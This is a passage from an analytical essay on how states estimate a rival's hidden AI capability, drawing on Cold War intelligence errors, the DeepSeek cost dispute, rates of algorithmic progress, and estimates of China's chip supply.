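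If preparing only cost money, W would be small and the argument for preparing would be strong. The Manhattan Project suggests that preparing can also do other harm. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on arms races, most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb did so mainly because they feared a German one. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a crash program, after his advisers said a bomb would take three to four years and so come too late for the war. The American project went ahead, absorbed 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944, and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. It also produced the secrets that Soviet spies stole.

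Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She adds that the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere when it tested the first bomb. But her source for the scientists' views, the Bulletin article, reports only that key participants such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. They could have regretted helping to create the weapon without blaming inaccurate assessments for the project's lack of caution.

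The Bulletin article also accepts that the scientists were "surely right" to press for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about the German program. The case therefore does not show that planning for the worst was foolish at the start, only that a project can continue after the fear that prompted it has gone. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Overestimates can also change what the rival does. McNamara, who wanted planners to assume the worst plausible case, said in his speech that each side's actions, "or even realistically potential actions", trigger reactions on the other side and so fuel an arms race (excerpted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Two governments that both plan for the worst can therefore speed up each other's programs even when neither has a hidden one. Preparing may even cause a rival to start a hidden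 program, in which case p depends partly on what the government itself does.

McNamara's worst case had a limit. He calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, so he could say this was enough whatever Moscow intended. Someone trying to stay ahead of a hidden AI program has no such number, because nobody has measured the capability they are trying to beat. Kuiken advised them to keep racing constantly.

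Some of the harm doesn't appear in a budget. A government that always assumes hidden work will find it very hard to accept an agreement to slow development, because no sign of compliance could reassure it. If slower development would have made both countries safer, W should include the loss of that agreement. It should also include any accident caused by a developer cutting corners in a race it wrongly thought was close.

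Garthoff's record of the 1950s gives some support to those who worry about overestimates. American agencies made errors in both directions. They underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers and uranium production, and overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters. None of these errors had an important influence on national policy. Garthoff considers two other errors more consequential, the bomber gap and the missile gap, and both were overestimates. The agencies had projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. Luck played a part in this record, because underestimating enemy forces does the most harm in a war, and the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

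Precautions also differ in expense and risk. Securing a laboratory's computers or collecting more intelligence costs little and doesn't threaten the rival much, so a 5% chance of a hidden program may be enough to justify either step. That same chance is a poor reason to skip safety tests or attack a data centre. Kuiken's assumption is reasonable when it leads to inexpensive, reversible steps, but it is much harder to justify as a reason for constant racing.

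### Chips as a ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China. *Why America Wins*, the group's reply, praises Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies but concludes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

The argument begins with chip manufacturing. The best chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Smuggling and legal loopholes have let many through, but by the essay's estimate China still had only about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, against 75% for the United States. Secret projects need chips just as public ones do, so if the estimate is roughly right, it limits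 what China can have built in secret as well as in public.

The essay argues that clever researchers are unlikely to make up the difference, for two reasons. First, algorithmic secrets leak. Companies hire away each other's researchers, read each other's papers and learn a good deal by using each other's models, so a large gap in algorithms should not last long. Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarge the pool of top research talent a thousandfold while the supply of compute stays the same, and found that progress became only about 25 times faster. By that estimate, a country with two to four times as many good researchers as its rival would gain very little from them.

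Anthropic takes a similar position. It describes algorithmic improvements as "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. It also notes that leading Chinese labs name scarce compute as a main constraint.

People who hold this view find DeepSeek less mysterious than Kuiken does. Early reports put the cost of training at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and says DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before the export controls took effect. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that anyone could have predicted R1's performance by extending scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used to build a model and its performance. The analysis she cites is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so it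 is not independent support for Anthropic's position. If these accounts are right, though, outsiders could have assessed DeepSeek without secret information but failed to count its chips or extend a trend line.

The ceiling also depends on algorithms, which a chip count leaves out. The margin between the leading projects is also smaller than the gap between the national shares. The AI Futures Project expected China to pool its chips in one national project with about 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. On those figures, the Chinese project would draw level if its algorithms were one and a half to two times as efficient as the American company's. The essay's case therefore depends on its claim that secrets leak, and leaks are least reliable when a government is trying hard to stop them. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten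 security but doubts that they can seal their laboratories completely by 2028, because many researchers would quit if they had to work without phones on a military base.

Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories have kept close to the frontier partly by distilling American models on a large scale. If that is true, a developer can obtain capabilities that it could not have developed alone with its own chips, which makes the ceiling even less reliable.

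The ceiling may not last either. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly. Counting chips is also much less useful to an analyst in Beijing studying American companies, because they have so many chips that the count rules out very little.

### Too little to see in either direction

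In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a way to deter any state from trying to be the first and only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that tried would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary, so it would hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The proposal requires outsiders to see a great deal, because the threat works only if each state can tell roughly how far the others have come.

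Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that states probably cannot reliably judge a rival's AI progress. They would mainly watch chips, compute and data centres, which are unreliable signs of progress. If the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips, it might conclude that China was surging ahead when China was really preparing a national cloud computing service. American spies might also miss a powerful new model architecture. Arnold treats DeepSeek as an example, since its developers credited better algorithms for part of their success.

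Speed makes a rival's progress harder to assess, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before any rival clearly understood what had happened. The work is also spread out, with at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress is also close enough to steal it. A state that fears sabotage might also spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

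Arnold thinks that an error in either direction could be catastrophic. A missed breakthrough could let one country dominate the others, and a false alarm could start a war. If so, W is no longer small compared with L. If the two were equal, a government would need to be more than 50% sure before acting, and evidence about a hidden program will rarely make it that sure. But fear may push governments to act sooner, since each can conclude that the other is about to strike and that it should strike first. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line, a nuclear attack. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable.

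In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. But they argue that the problem isn't specific to deterrence, because states racing towards superintelligence without it would know as little about each other and be as frightened. They also think states will have more time than Arnold fears. In their view, most projections have automated AI research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, and the data centres it needs are too large and too hot to move underground easily. They want states to agree on ways to verify what happens inside these data centres.

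This is a fair defence of deterrence, but it leaves Arnold's point about what outsiders can see now largely unanswered. Outsiders could learn more through verification, but only after rivals agree to it, which they have not yet done.

Arnold's evidence more strongly supports the claim that outsiders will misjudge when a breakthrough happens than the claim that they can know nothing useful. A government needs precise, current information to sabotage a project at the right time, but much less to rule out a hidden project several times larger than any known one. In 1961, for example, partial satellite coverage was enough to rule out a large Soviet missile force. Arnold also notes that Chinese companies' openly released models give American analysts some insight, and that poor security at American laboratories helps China. He recommends tracking algorithms, architectures, data efficiency, talent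 and energy as well as chips. That would be pointless if the obstacles were insurmountable, so his objection is best understood as a warning about how little states can see now.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Many people who publish estimates of a rival's AI program stand to gain from them. A laboratory that wants public money or lighter regulation benefits if officials believe the rival is close behind. One that wants tighter export controls has to show both that the controls work and that the lead could still disappear. Anthropic argues both in its paper, which calls the controls "incredibly successful" and describes a 2028 scenario in which China catches up with or overtakes the United States because Washington failed to tighten them. The measures Anthropic recommends would also hold back some of its competitors.

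Companies that sell chips have different incentives. A company that wants to sell to a rival country benefits from high estimates of that country's chip industry, because a ban looks pointless if the country can soon do without imports. The company also benefits from low estimates of the military danger. JPMorganChase reports that leading AI firms have told Washington that export and investment restrictions reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. According to Anthropic, the people in China who call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy.

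Government agencies can benefit from either high or low estimates. A military service that wants new weapons prefers a high estimate, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. An intelligence agency attracts less blame for a false alarm than for failing to foresee a threat. An office that enforces export controls could cite widespread smuggling to request a larger budget, or cite very little smuggling as proof of its success.

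Knowing an estimator's interests can help readers look for errors, but it does not prove the estimate wrong. The US Army's low count of Soviet missiles suited the Army's interests and was still closer to the truth than the Air Force's count. Garthoff gives another example from January 1960, when Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American national estimate was 4,325,000, a figure that came from the military services. Although Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile force, some people at the CIA thought he might be right about the soldiers. Garthoff lists Soviet manpower in the late 1950s among the substantial overestimates.

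Readers can check the parts of an estimate that don't depend on trusting its source, such as customs records or a published model's test scores. Governments can also separate the people who make estimates from those who benefit from them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any American government project to build AGI keep its intelligence on rivals strictly separate from the development teams, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. AI Frontiers offers a small example of independence, having published Arnold's criticism of Hendrycks's proposal even though Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief and his center funds it.

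### Five questions of fact

People who agreed completely about the costs of error could still disagree about what a rival has built. Their disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How much capability could a rival gain from algorithms that nobody outside knows about? If a hidden advance could double or triple efficiency, a chip count gives only a loose ceiling.
2. How many chips does the rival have, including those that it has smuggled, rented abroad or made itself? The ceiling cannot be more precise than this number.
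3. How much of the rival's visible performance comes from distillation? Outsiders who do not know may misjudge what the rival could develop by itself.
4. How far ahead of its released models are the ones that a developer keeps to itself? A gap of a few months would make Kuiken's assumption true but not very alarming.
5. Could a state hide an entire project, with its buildings, electricity and staff? If not, a rival would have to do its secret work inside facilities that outsiders already know about.

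## How much undisclosed algorithms could add

DeepSeek developed R1 from V3, a language model made up of many smaller networks, called experts, that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Such a model trains badly if some experts receive too much text and others too little. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) describes a remedy that a programmer could write in a few lines of code. Each expert has a number that raises or lowers its chance of selection. After every training step, the program lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

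An algorithmic improvement gives outsiders nothing physical to look for, and it can make a project harder to see because the same model needs fewer chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see a good deal of each other's projects as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

Outsiders can't measure a secret algorithm directly, but they can measure how fast published algorithms improve and then ask how far ahead of that pace a rival could get.

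### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an almost threefold fall each year. Bengio and colleagues also report a rate of about 3 times a year, but say that the studies cannot rule out rates from 2 to 6 times.

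Several newer estimates are much higher, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with less training compute than any model before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold in a weighted average. MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Some of the trend lines start from models such as Grok that used unusually large amounts of compute, which could exaggerate the fall. But a reply in the paper's online discussion reports that compute still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at performance levels without those models.

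Ho's estimate has also risen. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay Epoch AI published in February 2026, Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a lower figure from the price of running models at a given level of performance, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Looking only at open models, to exclude changes in profit margins, and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms.

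The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and tests soon stop showing progress because models score near the top. With such limited data, a few unusual models can distort the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved at that rate every month, it would increase 244 million-fold in a year. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, and Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating.

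Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that developers spend billions of dollars on data and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. An operation of that size involves contracts, payments and many workers, so it is harder to hide than an algorithm that takes only a few lines of code.

### Converting a compute gap into years

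Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. To draw level in effective compute, its algorithms must be ten times as efficient as the leader's. The yearly rate of improvement converts that factor into time:

years of lead needed = log(compute gap) / log(yearly improvement)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rival needs algorithms 2.1 years ahead of the leader's to close the gap. The table gives the lead needed at other rates and for a smaller gap.

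| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Lead that offsets a twofold gap | Lead that offsets a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Bengio and colleagues, low end | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | Bengio and colleagues, central figure | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Bengio and colleagues, high end | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 4 months | 1 year |
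| 20 times | MIRI, expectation for the next year | 3 months | 9 months |

A rival that starts level with the leader needs longer to build an algorithmic lead because the leader is also improving. If the rival's algorithms improved sixfold a year and the leader's threefold, the rival's advantage would double each year and take about 3.3 years to reach tenfold.

Fast progress both supports and weakens the worst-case estimate. If algorithms improve tenfold each year, a rival needs to be only one year ahead to offset a tenfold gap. But the rival's secret methods will also be out of date after a year, because the leader will have found equally good ones on its own.

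The size of the compute gap matters as much as the rate of algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's figures implied that a pooled Chinese project would need algorithms only one and a half to two times as efficient as the leading American company's to match it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that is a lead of four to eight months, which is much easier to imagine than a lead of two years. The gap can also grow. The compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a rival that started with a tenth of the leader's compute and added no chips would have a fiftieth a year later.

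### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. The company used a cluster of 2,048 chips and finished the main stage in under two months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

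R1 followed in January 2025, and many people took the $6 million or so to be the cost of the whole effort. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* reports that Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day. If DeepSeek could build such a model so cheaply, other companies might not need to buy so many chips.

At the end of that month, the research firm SemiAnalysis published very different estimates. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded it. The report put total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million.

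The $1.6 billion is an estimate for all the servers, which the two firms used for trading, research and serving customers as well as training the model. People sometimes cite it as the true cost of the model, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure. 20,000 H800s and H100s working on nothing else could have completed V3's final run in less than six days.

Later assessments made the run look less mysterious. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to the model's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This supports the reported figure but doesn't explain why the model performed so well, because the formulas predict only chip hours. On performance, Patel and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o, to which people compared V3, was already seven months old, and that matching an older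 model with less compute was normal.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. The training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It took 80 hours on 512 H800s. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China after October 2022, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is poor evidence of smuggling, because High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, when the sale was legal. American officials made a more serious allegation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.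 The *Nature* paper cannot settle what other chips DeepSeek had, because it is about one training run.

### One model, two alarms

DeepSeek's claim to have built a strong model at low cost alarmed people for two opposite reasons. Some believed the stated cost and concluded that China could do without large numbers of chips, which would make export controls nearly useless. Others doubted it and suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted, which would mean that chips were getting past the controls.

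Evidence against either conclusion could strengthen the other. Suppose we infer from the model that its developer had 100 units of effective compute. This could be 10 units of physical compute with algorithms ten times as efficient as the standard, or 50 units with algorithms twice as efficient. Finding no extra chips makes the efficiency explanation more likely, and finding that the algorithms are ordinary makes hidden chips more likely. Both inferences are sound, but an official who worries about China's progress in general could hear both findings and remain just as worried.

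Combining the most alarming half of each explanation is a mistake. Fifty units of compute with tenfold efficiency would be equivalent to 500 units, five times what the model shows. A company might have both, since it doesn't use all its chips for one run, but the model isn't evidence of that, and the extra chips and extra efficiency would each need separate evidence.

Patel and colleagues' analysis of R1 shows how easily missing information can be taken as evidence. The first paper on R1, in January, gave no compute figure, and they inferred that a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's account suggested. DeepSeek later published a small figure. Anyone who still suspected a large hidden effort could reply, perhaps correctly, that this figure did not cover everything, but they would then be counting both a missing figure and a low one as evidence of hidden chips.

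The claim of secret efficiency was easier to test, because DeepSeek had released the model and described its methods in detail. The company "basically showed its hand", said Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek was unusually efficient for its time, but because it published the methods responsible, the episode provides little evidence of how large an advantage a developer can keep secret.

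### Experiments take chips too

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference, but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Scarcity may push developers with less compute towards riskier and more efficient ideas. But according to the essay, most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, not final training runs, so these developers can test fewer ideas. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, also produced many of the most notable advances.

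A developer with fewer chips may also gain less from the same discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced individual parts of a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

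Two algorithmic improvements became more valuable as compute increased. One was the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. With very little compute, the total gain might have been only about 20 times.

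In one of their comparisons, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient at a level 30 times higher. If a new method's advantage grew with compute at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a gain about 2.6 times smaller. A discovery that made the leader ten times as efficient would make the rival about four times as efficient, so the table of leads above may overstate the rival's gains.

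However, the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude in compute, as Ho points out. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while V3 has 671 billion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar findings from a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together made it 3.5 times as efficient. The literature credits some methods that need large amounts of compute with gains of 10 to 50 times, but Josephson's team did not test those gains itself.

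A national project with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be very large. About 17 months ago, the leaders were training frontier models with a tenth of the compute they use now. Such a project could in principle find and use any improvement that they could find and use then. The dependence of algorithmic improvements on scale is therefore a serious obstacle for a small hidden laboratory, but less of one for a state that can spare tens of thousands of chips.

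### How long a secret lasts

Other developers often work out a new method even when its inventor doesn't explain it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked, but several laboratories had built their own within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance and catch up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI.

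If a method stays secret for seven months, its owner gets a seven-month lead over the field. That lead is a factor of 1.9 if algorithms improve threefold each year, 2.8 if they improve sixfold and 3.8 if they improve tenfold. Any of these would matter between rivals with similar numbers of chips, but none would make up for having a tenth as many chips.

A covert project might keep its secrets longer. When OpenAI released o1, it showed competitors that such a model was possible, and they then put effort into building one. A government that releases nothing gives no such hint. The known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders can't count the methods that never leaked.

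Published methods provide stronger evidence because an outsider with enough chips can run them and measure what they save. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Chinese developers also rely heavily on what others publish. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the origins of 17 innovations in DeepSeek's V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five, while the other twelve were available to everyone. More recently, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributed the success of a model by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, to scaling up known approaches with far fewer resources than its American competitors. Still, a long list of publications does not prove that a developer has disclosed everything.

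### Whether a small team could make a large jump

Barnett also gives the best evidence that a rival with few chips could make a major discovery. The study estimates how much compute the original researchers used in their published experiments for 36 innovations found in V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of an earlier generation. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware for this research.

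Published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The computation needed has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that required a significant amount. By 2028, a typical innovation might take about 1,000 H100s to develop, which is still few for a state. Barnett's data suggest that a rival would have enough chips to invent something important. But they do not measure how much each innovation helped, so they cannot show whether the next one would offset a tenfold gap.

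A single algorithmic discovery can bring a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017, the year it was invented. Reasoning models brought another jump, worth roughly a factor of ten on some tests. Gundlach and colleagues find that progress comes in rare large jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, so an average rate of 3 or 10 times a year is little help in predicting when the next jump will come.

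The whole field made two jumps of that size between 2012 and 2024, or about one every six years. For the worst-case estimate to be right, one particular rival must make the next jump, recognise its value with limited compute, and keep it secret until it has trained a model. That is less likely than a jump somewhere in the world, but it isn't negligible, and finding nothing in a search of buildings and chip shipments would hardly change the odds. Google published the Transformer, and competitors soon matched o1, so neither became a lasting secret. AI systems that carry out research could make jumps more frequent. Ho expects them to help most at companies that can run the most copies, which would favour the developers that already have the most chips.

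These limits are less reassuring to an analyst in Beijing, because American companies have the chips to run many experiments and to use methods that help only at large scale. Barnett had to leave out their closed models because the study relied on developers that publish how they train. If one of these companies made an advance as important as the Transformer and kept it secret, its compute would multiply the advantage, and the analyst's best hope of learning about it early would be a leak.

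## How uncertain the rival's chip total is

Better algorithms multiply the compute a rival has, so estimating its maximum capability requires estimating its maximum number of chips. China's total consists of chips it imported legally, chips its own companies supplied, smuggled chips, and foreign chips its companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all four through roughly the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5.

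| Part of the total | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 | Early sales of a chip sold worldwide |
| Chinese suppliers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2 | Number and true speed of Huawei's chips |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 7 | Smuggling that nobody detects |
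| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 | Customers that cloud companies do not name |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 | |

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold to China. After the first export controls in October 2022, Nvidia also designed weaker chips for Chinese buyers, so an analyst can assume that nearly all of those went to China. The A100 is harder to trace because Nvidia sold it everywhere before the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, but they come to only 62,000 H100e, so even a large error would barely change the total.

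The choice of unit matters more. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, the last of the special designs, but they count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. However, the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. A total in H100e is therefore a fair guide to how large a model China could train, but it understates how many users China could serve.

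China's legal chip total could soon rise sharply. In January 2026 the United States began to license exports to China of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has better memory. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese firms. That would nearly double China's legal imports. But in June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy the chips Washington had approved. An analyst who counted approvals as deliveries would have added 400,000 chips that China did not yet have.

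### Chips from Chinese suppliers

American officials estimated that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a figure the House Select Committee repeats. Private estimates are about four times as high. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected 805,000 for that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000.

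Part of the difficulty is yield, the share of a factory's chips that work. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Defects fall roughly evenly across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of dies about six times as large would. At that rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with about 35% of the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers a factory processed could therefore still be wrong about its output by a factor of two.

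Huawei also had a stockpile of dies made abroad. Taiwan's TSMC made nearly three million for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei, which US rules had barred from such purchases since 2020. Outside researchers discovered this only in October 2024, when they found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware notes that the stockpile was enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs. A count of finished Huawei chips would include these dies. If the American officials were instead estimating what Chinese factories can make, they would have left the dies out, which could explain much of the fourfold gap.

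Memory is the third cause of disagreement. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to its logic dies, and China has only begun to make HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. An Ascend 910C needs eight such stacks, so the stockpile is enough for at most about 1.6 million chips. The House Select Committee says that China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not reached mass production of HBM and that the country has virtually no domestic supply. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller firm to make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend chips.

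Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. That total includes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls the last number highly speculative. It is based on unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming that they came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. Two analysts who accepted this breakdown could still report Huawei's output as 240,000 or 1.5 million, depending on whether they counted only chips with Chinese HBM.

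Even if the number of chips is known, their total computing power is uncertain. The 1.5 million chips would amount to 880,000 H100e, almost as much as Chinese suppliers had provided in all previous years by ChinaTalk's count, but less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Even at the extremes of the estimated ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Real performance is probably lower than rated performance. A 910C is rated at about 77% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Analysts also disagree about which company supplies China most. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in rated computing power over the past year, while the research firm IDC gave Nvidia 55% of China's AI server market in 2025 and all Chinese chip firms together 41%, according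 to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

The official and private figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold, by 605,000 chips, but the difference has a smaller effect on China's total. If all of those chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 465,000 H100e, or a sixth of the 2.8 million total.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early attempt to estimate the scale of chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its researchers drew on reports from six news outlets, including one about an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Smugglers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. The researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers'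 claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable.

CNAS then built a probabilistic model of two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy fairly small lots of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on to China. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from chip or server makers, and re-export a portion. Nobody knows how many such companies there are or how much each one buys, so the researchers gave each unknown a range of plausible values. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked a random value from every range and calculated the total. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, given the ranges the researchers chose.

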